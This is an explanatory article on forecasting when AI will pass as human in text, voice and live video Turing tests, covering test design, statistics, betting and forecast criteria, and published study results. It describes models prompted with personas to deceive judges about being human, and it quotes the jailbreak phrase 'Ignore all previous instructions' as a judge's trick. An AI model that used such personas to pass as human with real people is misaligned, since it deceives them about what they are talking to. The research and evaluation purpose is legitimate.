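# Forecasting when AI will pass as human in video and conversation

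## What is being forecast

On 1 October 2026, the San Francisco start-up Tavus announced in a post, *Griffin*, that its new AI system for live video calls was the first to pass a "real-time, video Turing test". In the company's own study, after a one-minute call, 48% of participants thought they had talked with a real person.

In a Turing test, a person holds a conversation and then decides whether the partner was a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 for typed messages, and researchers and companies have since extended it to speech and video. An AI system reaches the imitation milestone when judges in a specified test cannot reliably tell it from a person. The forecasting question is when AI will reach that milestone in text, voice and live video conversations.

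The forecast specifies a test because the date depends on it. A system that passes for a minute with someone who expects a human may fail quickly with someone who is trying to detect a machine. The milestone is to pass as some human. Impersonating a specific person to their sister or bank manager is a different problem, because the system also needs that person's face, voice and memories.

### Turing's game and his forecast

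In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing found the question of whether machines can think too loosely worded to answer and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which by asking questions. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help, though insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't use tone of voice as a clue. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

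The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the form of the test that is now usual, in which an interrogator questions one person and one machine and has to say which is the person. This is a three-party test. The interrogator is also called the judge, and those being questioned are called witnesses, a word Turing himself used. In a two-party test, the judge questions a single witness and says whether it is human. Turing knew this form too, and compared it to the oral examination that shows whether a pupil has understood something or has only learnt it "parrot fashion".

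The judge may ask anything, and the machine may lie. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise reveal it as a machine.

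His forecast was that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would be good enough at the game to fool people fairly often: given five minutes to ask questions, an average interrogator would have no better than a "70 per cent. chance" of telling correctly which party was which. (He measured storage in binary digits. By his count the Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 of them, so he was betting on roughly a six-thousandfold increase.)

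In a three-party test, a judge must choose between one human and one machine, and the pass rate is the share of trials in which the judge mistakes the machine for the human. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the imitation milestone is a pass rate of about 50%. Turing forecast a pass rate of 30%, which is a lower bar, because a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell the two apart fairly often.

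There is a dispute over whether Turing meant the 30% as a pass mark, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, instead takes the scoring rule from the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Under that rule, the machine does well if judges misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. Turning the rule into a percentage requires running the man-and-woman game as well. The rule's modern counterpart is the human baseline, the rate at which judges take real people for human in the same test. The baseline matters most in two-party tests, where suspicious judges reject some real people too. A pass rate of 48% would be close to perfect imitation if real people passed half the time, but far from it if they passed 95% of the time.

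Two years after the paper, Turing gave a much later date. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". That means 2052 or later, compared with his earlier date of roughly 2000. He may have grown more cautious, but the different rules could also explain the gap. The earlier forecast was for a 30% pass rate with average judges and five minutes of questioning, while the later one was for a real chance of withstanding unlimited questioning.

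The rules of Turing's test are still disputed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, Turing did not fix the length of the game or the number of rounds, and no reported test has met the conditions he did specify. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* presents a recent study of text chat as the first rigorous trial of large language models (the kind of AI behind today's chatbots) by Turing's method. Part of the disagreement seems to be over whether a few minutes of questioning is Turing's test or a cut-down version of it, and his paper gives some support to both sides.

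### The four steps of imitation

Turing deliberately excluded faces and voices from his test. He did not want to mark a machine down for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions", and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. A video Turing test includes both faces and voices, so imitation comes in four steps (text, voice, recorded video and live audio-visual conversation), each of which gives the judge new evidence.

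In a text conversation, the judge has only the words and the speed at which they arrive. Judges can identify a machine because it shows too much knowledge, answers too fast or writes too evenly. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the study behind the UC San Diego account, found that judges relied more on style and conversational flow than on what a witness knew.

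Voice adds intonation, breath and hesitation, and it makes timing far more revealing. A four-second gap that would pass for typing in a text chat sounds like a fault on the telephone. The machine also has to judge whether the other person has finished or is only thinking, and if it treats every pause as the end of a turn, it will keep interrupting. Much of the trouble comes from how these systems are built. Tavus explains that most real-time AI is a cascade of separate systems that transcribe speech, write a reply, voice it and, on video, animate a face. Each hand-over adds delay. The transcript also drops the speaker's tone, so the reply to a painful confession may come late and in the wrong voice.

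Recorded video adds a body and a scene. Lips have to match sounds, hands need the right number of fingers, and an object that passes behind a chair should come out the other side unchanged. Viewers can pause and replay the clip, but they cannot ask the person on the screen anything, and the maker can spend hours on it and throw away bad takes. In a recorded-clip test, people judge finished audio or video without interacting with it. Such a test can be easier for a machine than a telephone call, even when it includes video, because the machine doesn't have to respond to anyone.

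Live audio-visual conversation combines all of this in real time, so the witness can't redo a response. The main new difficulty is how the witness behaves while the judge is speaking. People nod, frown, murmur "mm-hm" and start to answer before the other person has finished. A nod, smile or "mm-hm" that shows attention without taking the turn is called a backchannel, and a system that can listen and watch while it speaks is called full-duplex. A cascade that waits for silence before it does anything shows a face that doesn't react while the judge talks. The judge can also ask the witness to turn its head, pick up a cup or say what the judge is holding, which no clip has to do.

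At every step, the result also depends on what the judges know and what they are trying to do. Informed judges know beforehand that the witness may be an AI, and adversarial judges actively try to expose it. Tavus's participants were neither informed nor adversarial, because the company had told them they would be talking to another human, according to Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026).

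### Footage, behaviour and capability

People who discuss AI that "passes as human" tend to conflate three achievements: producing realistic footage, behaving like a person in conversation, and being as capable as a person. A system can achieve any one without the others.

Tavus's own products provide an example of realistic footage without person-like behaviour. The company describes Phoenix-4.5, the model that draws its avatars' faces, as the most realistic on the market, and says that people in blind comparisons preferred it two to one over its nearest competitor, though Tavus is an interested party. The video system that Tavus offered before Griffin used Phoenix-4.5 for the face. Yet Mediasat reported that, under conditions similar to those of the Griffin study, only one participant in 41 took that system for a person. Tavus attributes the difference to listening and timing.

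The typed chats run by Jones and Bergen are an example of person-like behaviour without a face or great cleverness. Judges chatted with a human and an AI together for five minutes. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges were detecting a difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that the test now measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence. The models also needed people to tell them how to appear human. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the character instructions and 38% without them, which Bergen took as a sign that the models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

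The same experiment also shows that a capable model doesn't necessarily behave like a person. Without the character instructions, GPT-4.5 had a pass rate of only 36%, even though it had the same knowledge as with them and could answer many questions faster and more accurately than its judges. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model with wide general knowledge, had a pass rate of 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

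Turing recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail his game. A man who tried to pass as a machine would likewise fail at once because of his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Copeland interprets Turing's paper as saying that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. It is harder to say whether success is even sufficient now that well-placed spelling mistakes can help a machine win.

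A forecaster has to separate passing as human in video from passing in conversation because the evidence for each is different. Extending a trend in the quality of generated clips gives a date for realistic footage, which could be years too early or too late for conversation. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, are about capability rather than passing as human, and definitions of AGI differ enough that each forecaster has to state one.

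### How to read a forecast

These forecasts usually consist of probabilities for different dates. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 10% chance that some system passes a precisely described live test by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045.

The median date is the end of 2031, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as after. The median may not be the single most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045, and if a forecaster is well calibrated, about one event in five will fall outside their 80% intervals. This interval extends four years before the median and fourteen years after it. Technology forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because a future event can't happen before today but can be delayed indefinitely.

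The probability of a pass by a given date is cumulative. The 50% for 2031 includes the 10% for 2027, which leaves 40% for 2028 through 2031. Each year without a pass is therefore evidence. If no system has passed by the end of 2027, the chance of a pass by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, and the median moves later even though nothing else has changed.

Some forecasters also allow for the event never happening, which makes their median dates easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event ever happens and a median date of 2035 if it does. The chance that it happens by 2035 is then half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

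On platforms where many people forecast the same question, the headline figure is often the community median, which is the middle date or probability. If five people answer 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040 and 2060, the median is 2030 and the average is 2037. If the last answer were 2200 instead, the average would jump to 2065 but the median would still be 2030. This stability is useful, but the median doesn't show how far apart the forecasts are.

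These numbers mean little without resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when a forecast came true. A newspaper might print two very different questions under the same headline about a video Turing test. One is whether, by the end of 2026, a company will report that at least 40% of participants in a live video test took its AI for a human. The other requires informed judges, ten-minute calls, human witnesses in the same test and an outside team to run it. A sensible forecaster could have given the first question 60% and the second 5% on the same day. The Griffin announcement resolves the first as yes, in October, but leaves the second open.

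Turing's forecast was more specific than most. He gave a length for the conversation, a level of accuracy, a computer size and an approximate date. But he did not say who counts as an average interrogator or how many of them a fair trial needs, and "about fifty years" is not an exact deadline. Anyone judging the forecast in 2000 would have had to settle those points first.

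## Writing a milestone that can be judged

Anyone who writes a question about the imitation milestone has to make eight choices: how many witnesses each judge meets, what the judges know, how hard they try, how long they have, what medium they use, who they are, what result counts as a pass, and whether real people take the same test. Any one of these can move the date by years.

### Setting up the test

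In a two-party test, the judge has nobody to compare the witness with and must rely on their own idea of how people behave. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that these ideas differ from judge to judge and may be wrong. A three-party test puts a real person alongside the machine, which makes small oddities easier to notice and usually moves the forecast date later. It also reduces the effect of a judge's general suspicion or trust. In a two-party test, a suspicious judge can call everyone a machine and a trusting one can call everyone a person, which changes the pass rate without any change in the AI. A three-party test prevents this by making the judge pick one of two witnesses.

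Using judges who haven't been told they might be talking to an AI moves the date earlier, probably by more than any other choice. In the Tavus study, according to Mediasat, more than half of the participants said it had never crossed their minds that they might not be talking to a person. Since they weren't examining the avatar, the study measured whether anything about it was odd enough to make them suspicious. That is useful to someone worried about fraud, but it is a much easier milestone. The instructions to informed judges matter too. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of written answers to questions about short stories, told every judge that one of two answers came from a person and the other from an AI. It asked some judges to find the human's answer and others to find the AI's. The two questions are logically equivalent but could lead judges to look for different signs, so the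 rules should specify the wording.

An informed judge may still just chat about the weekend. An adversarial judge tries to expose the AI, for example by asking the witness to pass a hand slowly in front of its face. If the picture breaks up every time, other judges will soon hear of the trick, and the pass rate will collapse until the developers fix the fault. Adversarial tests therefore move the date later. The human witnesses also have to make an effort, because a bored person who types "idk lol" for five minutes is easy to mistake for a bad chatbot, which helps the machine pass.

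Longer tests also mean later dates. If the machine has a 2% chance of giving itself away in each minute of conversation, its chance of exposure is about 10% after five minutes and about 91% after two hours. The real risk is unlikely to be constant. Mediasat reported that the people who became suspicious of Tavus's avatar usually did so within the first 20 seconds, so for some systems the opening may matter more than the next nine minutes. But a two-hour conversation tests abilities that a short one barely does, such as whether the witness remembers what it said an hour earlier. Long tests also cost more, and a pass can't be reported until someone funds the test.

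Live video gives judges more evidence than text does, so AI should pass as human in video later than in text if the tests are otherwise equal. If the rules allow any medium, the question will resolve on whichever is easiest for the AI. A bad connection hides faults, so the result of a video test with no minimum picture quality will depend partly on the judge's internet connection.

Judges who are experts in AI know where current systems fail, so using them makes the date later than using a sample of the public would. *Normality and the Turing Test* notes that Turing wrote of "an average interrogator" in the singular, and takes the average to describe the whole group of judges rather than each member. On that reading, an AI could reach 50% by fooling half the judges every time and the other half never. To prevent this, a question writer can add a second requirement, such as a minimum pass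 rate among the best tenth of judges, but then each judge has to do several trials. For now, the rules should specify human judges. AI models would be cheaper, but *Human or Machine?* (Li et al., 2026), which ran a Turing test on systems that converse in speech, found that off-the-shelf models were unreliable judges.

### Three different thresholds

The last two choices, the pass mark and the human baseline, are best made together. Headlines about passing a Turing test mix up at least three thresholds: the AI fools 30% of judges, judges choose the AI as often as they choose the human, and the AI does as well as real people in the same test.

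A three-party test shows the gap between a 50% pass rate and the 30% in Turing's forecast. Suppose judges spot the machine with certainty in some share *d* of the trials and guess in the rest. They pick the machine in half of their guesses, so the pass rate is (1 − *d*)/2. At a pass rate of 50%, *d* is zero. At 30%, *d* is 40%, so the machine meets Turing's threshold even though judges identify it with certainty in two out of five trials. Under these assumptions the difference is considerable, though *Normality and the Turing Test* describes Turing's threshold as only slightly easier than 50%.

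Judges can also pick the machine as the human more often than they pick the real person, as they did with GPT-4.5 73% of the time in Jones and Bergen's study. Most people would still call that a pass, and a question writer can make this explicit by putting "at least" before the required rate.

The result of a two-party test can depend on whether the AI's score is compared with 50% or with the human baseline, which is how often judges take real people for human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges took GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for a human 54% of the time in five-minute two-party chats. They took real people for human more often than that, so GPT-4 passed the 50% threshold but fell short of the human baseline.

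The choice of threshold can shift the forecast date by years. Suppose real people pass a two-party test 80% of the time, and an AI's pass rate starts at 30% in 2026 and rises ten points a year. The AI would meet a 30% threshold in 2026, a 50% threshold in 2028 and the human baseline in 2031. Using a human baseline can also make the date earlier. If informed judges are so suspicious that real people pass only 45% of the time, an AI can match people before it reaches 50%.

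### How many trials

A measured pass rate is an estimate, and a small test gives a rough one. The usual 95% margin of error, *m*, shrinks as the number of trials, *n*, grows:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the true pass rate. When *p* is near 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, so a margin of ten points (*m* = 0.10) takes 0.9604/0.01, or about 96 trials. A margin of five points takes 0.9604/0.0025, or about 385, because halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. In the Tavus study, 26 of 54 participants took the avatar for a person, which gives a margin of about 13 points, so the true rate for that setup could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%.

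The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 20 judges do five trials each, the test has 100 verdicts, but a judge who is easily fooled in one trial is probably easily fooled in the others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one judge's verdicts, the 100 trials carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. *Beyond pass or fail* avoided the problem by giving each judge a single trial.

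Comparing an AI with a human baseline takes more trials than measuring one rate, because both rates are uncertain. To measure the difference to within ten points when both are near 50%, a team needs about 193 calls with the AI and 193 with people, four times the total for a single rate.

Small tests cause a further problem when the rule for passing is that judges do "no better than chance". With 20 trials the margin of error is about 22 points, so a pass rate of 35% isn't significantly different from 50%, and a developer could make passing easier by running fewer trials. Jones and Bergen reported that judges picked LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the people it competed against. Such a finding is weaker evidence that a model passes as human when the test is small. A safer rule would require the bottom of the margin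 of error to stay above some floor, such as 40%, which makes a small test harder to pass.

### The rules of four existing milestones

The oldest milestone that forecasters still use is a bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have a $20,000 bet on whether a machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil thinks it will. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, runs the bet. Kurzweil set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

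Two more milestones come from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. One is from *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), for which Matthew Barnett wrote the definitions. He had already asked the site's forecasters about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The other is one of four parts of a question about general AI. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of that question from February 2026. The fourth milestone comes from Manifold, where people trade play money on predictions. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that can pass "a high quality, adversarial Turing test".

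| Milestone | Judges and witnesses | Length | Medium | What counts as a pass | Live video needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Three judges; three people and one computer | Two hours per witness | Typed messages | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank is at least equal to that of two of the people | No, text only |
| Barnett's question on Metaculus | Experts on AI, both as judges and as human witnesses | At least two hours | Any that allows natural language | At least half of judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the people | No, but allowed |
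| General AI question, in the copy by Longterm Wiki | Judges with instructions to unmask the computer | Two hours | Text, images and audio files | "Reliably pass", with no figure; one demonstration is enough | No |
| "High quality" test on Manifold | Judges and people who both try to beat the AI | No figure of its own | None named | No figure of its own | No |

The Kurzweil–Kapor rules are the most detailed. Three judges each interview four candidates for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The human witnesses must be strangers to the judges and may not use a computer to boost their intelligence. The candidates may invent their life stories. The rules are demanding, but three judges is a very small sample.

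If the computer imitated humans perfectly, each judge would rank the four candidates at random and call the lowest-ranked one the machine. The computer would then pass a given trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. Kurzweil's rules don't say how the results of the three trials combine. The perfect imitation would pass the whole test about 92% of the time if it has to pass only one trial, and about 18% of the time if it has to pass all three. A committee of three, with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two, would have to settle which rule applies.

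The bet also has only one referee, the Long Now Foundation. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves solely on the Foundation's announcement, and its creator specified that no other Turing test counts. Kurzweil can, however, call for a session before 2029 if he provides or raises the money.

Barnett's question sets strict conditions but a lenient pass mark. Judges and human witnesses must know the ways in which current AI fails, and must make what he calls a "good-faith attempt, in the best of their abilities" to beat the AI. With five human witnesses, though, the AI passes if half of the judges rate it above at least one of them. A perfect imitation would do this with five judges in six, because its chance of coming last of six is one in six. So an AI can pass even if almost half of the judges correctly name it as the impostor, when only one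 in six would do so by luck. With one human witness, the same rule becomes the ordinary 50% test. The difficulty of the milestone therefore depends on the number of human witnesses, which Barnett left open.

The general AI question is the least useful of the four as a guide to imitation. An AI must also assemble a complicated model car, score highly on a test of knowledge across many fields and solve programming problems, so its date can come long after a pass in conversation. Manifold's mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists three ways it can resolve: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The question could therefore resolve without anyone running a Turing test. The mirror requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test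 as well as an average of 90%, while the Longterm Wiki copy requires only the average. Anyone citing a forecast should save the rules as they stood that day.

On Manifold, the creator of the "high quality" market cites Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet as proposed criteria and labels the rules a draft. The outcome depends on whether a capable system exists, so no test has to be held, and traders disagree about what would count. When Jones and Bergen published the 73% result for GPT-4.5, one trader took it as strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon. Another replied that a sensible judge should never pick the AI as the human more than half the time, because tossing a coin would do better. A commenter who agreed with that reply took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, science PhDs as human witnesses and hours for each interview, none of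 which the draft specifies.

None of the four requires live video. In Barnett's question, either a two-hour video call or a typed chat could count. Any video test strict enough to meet his definitions would also resolve his question, so his date can't fall after that of an equally strict video milestone, though it could fall well before. Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test* allows only the text, images and audio files that the general AI question allows, and also requires the judges to be AI experts.

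One market does concern live video, but its standard is very casual. Manifold's *Will I have a convincing video call* was about whether a product would let the market's creator hold such a call with an AI avatar before July 2025. The lip movements had to be good enough that "the median American wouldn't notice if they weren't paying much attention", and the delay could be slightly longer than in normal conversation. At the start of July 2025, the creator said they intended to resolve it as no.

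### A draft for live video

A stricter question needs to fix the eight choices and specify who runs the test and when the question resolves. The draft below is one way to do this.

**Question: On what date will an AI system first pass a live video imitation test under these rules?**

1. **Calls.** Each judge has two live video calls of ten minutes, one with a person and one with the AI, in random order, and then says which was the person. Both calls use the same software, the same resolution of at least 720p and the same compression.
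2. **Judges.** At least 400 adults take part, and each judges one pair of calls. The organizers recruit them from the general public, tell them that one witness is an AI, give them a page of known weaknesses in such systems and pay a bonus for a correct answer. Judges may ask a witness to do anything that a seated person can do on camera.
3. **Witnesses.** The people are strangers to the judges, use no AI and earn a bonus when the judge picks them. The AI may follow any prior instructions and invent a life story, but no person may help it during a call. It doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular.
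4. **Pass mark.** Judges pick the AI as the person in at least 45% of the pairs. The organizers publish the rules for excluding failed calls before the first one.
5. **Organizers.** A team with no financial tie to the developer runs the test, registers its plan in advance and publishes every verdict. If anyone tests the same version of a system again, all its trials count together.
6. **Date.** The question resolves to the day on which the results become public. If no system has passed by the end of 2045, it resolves as "after 2045".
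7. **Disputes.** Three people, named when the question opens, decide by majority. They apply these rules and may not add conditions.

The draft is a three-party test in which the judge makes two video calls, one after the other, since holding both at once would be awkward. The pass mark is 45% because even a perfect imitation won't score exactly 50%. With 400 judges, a perfect imitation reaches that mark about 98% of the time, and a machine whose true pass rate is 40% reaches it only about 2% of the time. Repeat trials count together because a developer who could run 20 separate tests of that weaker machine would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one pass.

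Ten minutes is a compromise, because 800 calls of that length would take about 133 hours of conversation, and two-hour calls would take 1,600. Someone who cares about long deception, such as a fake colleague on a project, should use the longer calls and expect AI to reach the milestone later.

The draft also counts only tests that happen. On Manifold, one trader doubted that anyone would train an AI to lie to the extent that a serious test requires. If so, the date could slip indefinitely even if the capability existed. That may be too pessimistic, since GPT-4.5 needed only written instructions to play a human in a five-minute chat. But before a wider launch, Tavus plans to make its commercial system tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to Mediasat. Testers would then need the company's permission to turn the notice off. A writer who wants the date of the capability itself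 could let the panel estimate it, though this would lead to more arguments.

A looser draft might read, "An AI passes the video Turing test when about half of the people who talk with it on a live call think it is human." One reader takes this literally, so it allows a one-minute call, participants who expect a human, and a study run by the developer. For that reader, the question resolved on 1 October 2026, when Tavus published its figure of 48%. Another reader thinks "Turing test" requires informed, adversarial judges and a call of more than one minute. For that reader, the question is still open, and if their median date is 2031, the two readings are about five years apart. Prediction-market traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality in the rules, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains.

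In 2014, the organizers of a text-based competition declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed Turing's test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, Kurzweil could have tried to claim his winnings, but he posted a transcript, found the chatbot lacking, and expected a long run of dubious claims to follow. Someone who had bet on "an AI passes the Turing test" with no further rules could have collected in 2014 under a loose reading, or in 2025, after Jones and Bergen's result, under a stricter one. Under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, they might have to wait until 2029 to find out whether they had won.

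## Measuring text and voice conversation

In typed chats of five to fifteen minutes, ordinary judges can no longer reliably tell the best AI systems from people. They still could with speech in September 2025, when listeners mistook the best of nine voice systems for a person only 31% of the time. For a forecast, it matters that the text judges had no training and the speech judges only listened to recordings.

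### Five minutes of typing

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the source of the 73% figure for GPT-4.5, reports three experiments, two with five-minute chats and one with fifteen-minute chats. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal PNAS in May 2026.

The five-minute experiments had 284 participants, of whom 126 were psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge typed to a person and an AI side by side on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and knew that one was an AI. At the end, the judge said which witness was human, how confident they were and why. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The typical chat had eight messages, about four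 from each side, and lasted 4.2 minutes.

Each judge met four different AI witnesses and gave at most one verdict on each, which mostly avoids correlated verdicts.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each came in two versions. Both versions had the rules of the game, a description of the interface and a list of news stories from after the model's training. The plain version had little else besides an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. The other version also had a persona, reprinted in *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the transcripts. The model had to play a 19-year-old who likes video games, is "a bit nerdy and introverted" and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. Most of its replies had to be under five words, with no full stops or apostrophes and a little slang, and it had to avoid seeming to know too much about the world. The software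 also delayed each reply briefly to imitate typing.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two models after a pilot with five prompts and seven models, so the pass rates below show what AI can do with some human help and selection.

| AI witness | All judges | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
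| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The study included ELIZA, a 1960s program, to check that judges were not choosing at random or readily believing that any chatbot was human. In either case, ELIZA would have scored near 50%, but it scored well below that in both groups. More surprisingly, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 without the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

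With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% among both undergraduates and Prolific workers, so it meets all three thresholds that get confused in headlines. LLaMa's result is less certain. Its overall 56% combines 65% among Prolific workers with 45% among undergraduates, who picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games. The margin of error on the undergraduate figure is about nine points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50%, but it would fail a rule that required the bottom of the margin to be above 40%. By Jones and Bergen's rule, even GPT-4.5 without the persona passed among Prolific workers, at 42% over 76 games.

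The gap between students and Prolific workers as judges is as large as many of the gaps between models. UC San Diego's account suggests that students did better because they shared common ground with the human witnesses and could ask about campus life. Students also asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that both groups used, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the gap. A test among strangers seems to be easier for AI than a test among people with something in common, so a forecaster should check which kind a forecasting question requires.

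Earlier tests were less demanding. In a public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 with its best prompt passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Jones and Bergen note in the PNAS paper that GPT-4o with a persona later reached 77% in a two-party test. When other researchers gave judges a human witness for comparison, the judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

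The 49.7% figure from 2023 and the 73% figure from 2025 come from different kinds of test, so a line drawn through them is a poor basis for a forecast. The 2023 figure is also for the prompt that did best in that same test, so luck probably raised it a little. In the later study, the prompt was chosen in a pilot and then tested on new games in the main experiments.

### What judges asked

Most judges did not question the witnesses very hard. They made small talk about the witness's day, job or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% (a game could fall into several categories). They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They tested whether it knew about its situation, such as the weather or the look of the game, in 13%, and tested its knowledge and reasoning in 12%.

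Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because language models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message like "Ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its instructions.

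When judges gave reasons for their verdicts, they cited linguistic style, such as a typo, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions, in 23%. Many just had a feeling. In the 2023 test, the leading reasons were linguistic style, at 35%, and social and emotional traits, at 27%.

Judges were most accurate when they looked at how a witness handled questions, or when they noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. This explains why the persona limits the model's knowledge.

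### Objections to the text result

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to address the possible objection that five minutes is too short. The time limit was 15 minutes, and judges couldn't finish early. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games with a median of 22 messages each, nearly three times as many as in the earlier experiments. Jones and Bergen tested LLaMa and GPT-5, since OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. They say three systems reached a pass rate of at least 50% with suitable prompts. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so in the five-minute experiments, so the third must be GPT-5 in the longer chats.

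That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a five-minute limit, but Prolific workers were also easier to fool than undergraduates, who picked LLaMa as the human in only 45% of five-minute games. Nobody ran the longer test on undergraduates. In the short chats, judges of LLaMa were more accurate in longer games, which hints that more time helps judges against some models, but the effect across all witnesses was small and not significant. The interviews in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet last two hours, eight times as long as the longest chats in this study.

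Another objection is that the judges were amateurs. Jones and Bergen found that age, self-reported knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on judges' accuracy. But in the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, and so were people who had played more games. In the speech test by Li et al., listeners who were most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar.

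All of these measures rely on self-reported knowledge, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how to expose one. Barnett's Metaculus question requires professional experts as judges, and none of the studies used them, so passing a five-minute test with members of the public as judges is weak evidence about when that question will resolve.

Judges who used crude tricks, such as nonsense messages and jailbreaks, were better at spotting the models. Jones and Bergen note that they can't tell whether the tricks exposed the models or whether these judges were more skilful in general. Telling a random half of the judges to use the tricks could settle this. If the tricks do work, the pass rates here overstate how often the models would pass an adversarial test.

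AI appears to have passed as human in 2025 in short text chats with informed but mostly casual judges. Whether it can pass a strict adversarial test with expert judges and long interviews is still an open question.

### Judging finished transcripts

Researchers can run the test without a live judge by giving someone a finished conversation and asking whether the witness was human. This is much cheaper, but the reader can't ask follow-up questions. Li et al. mention an earlier study of this kind by Ishika Rathi and colleagues, who had both people and AI models read conversations. The title gives the result: *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024).

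In an inverted test, a machine is the judge. Stuart Watt proposed this in 1996 to test whether a machine has an everyday understanding of minds. In his version, a machine would pass if it judged about as well as people do. Hager and colleagues, a group that includes Jones, turned the idea into a benchmark using the games from the five-minute experiments. They dropped the shortest dialogues and kept 557 pairs, each with one human witness and one AI witness. The judge has to say which is which.

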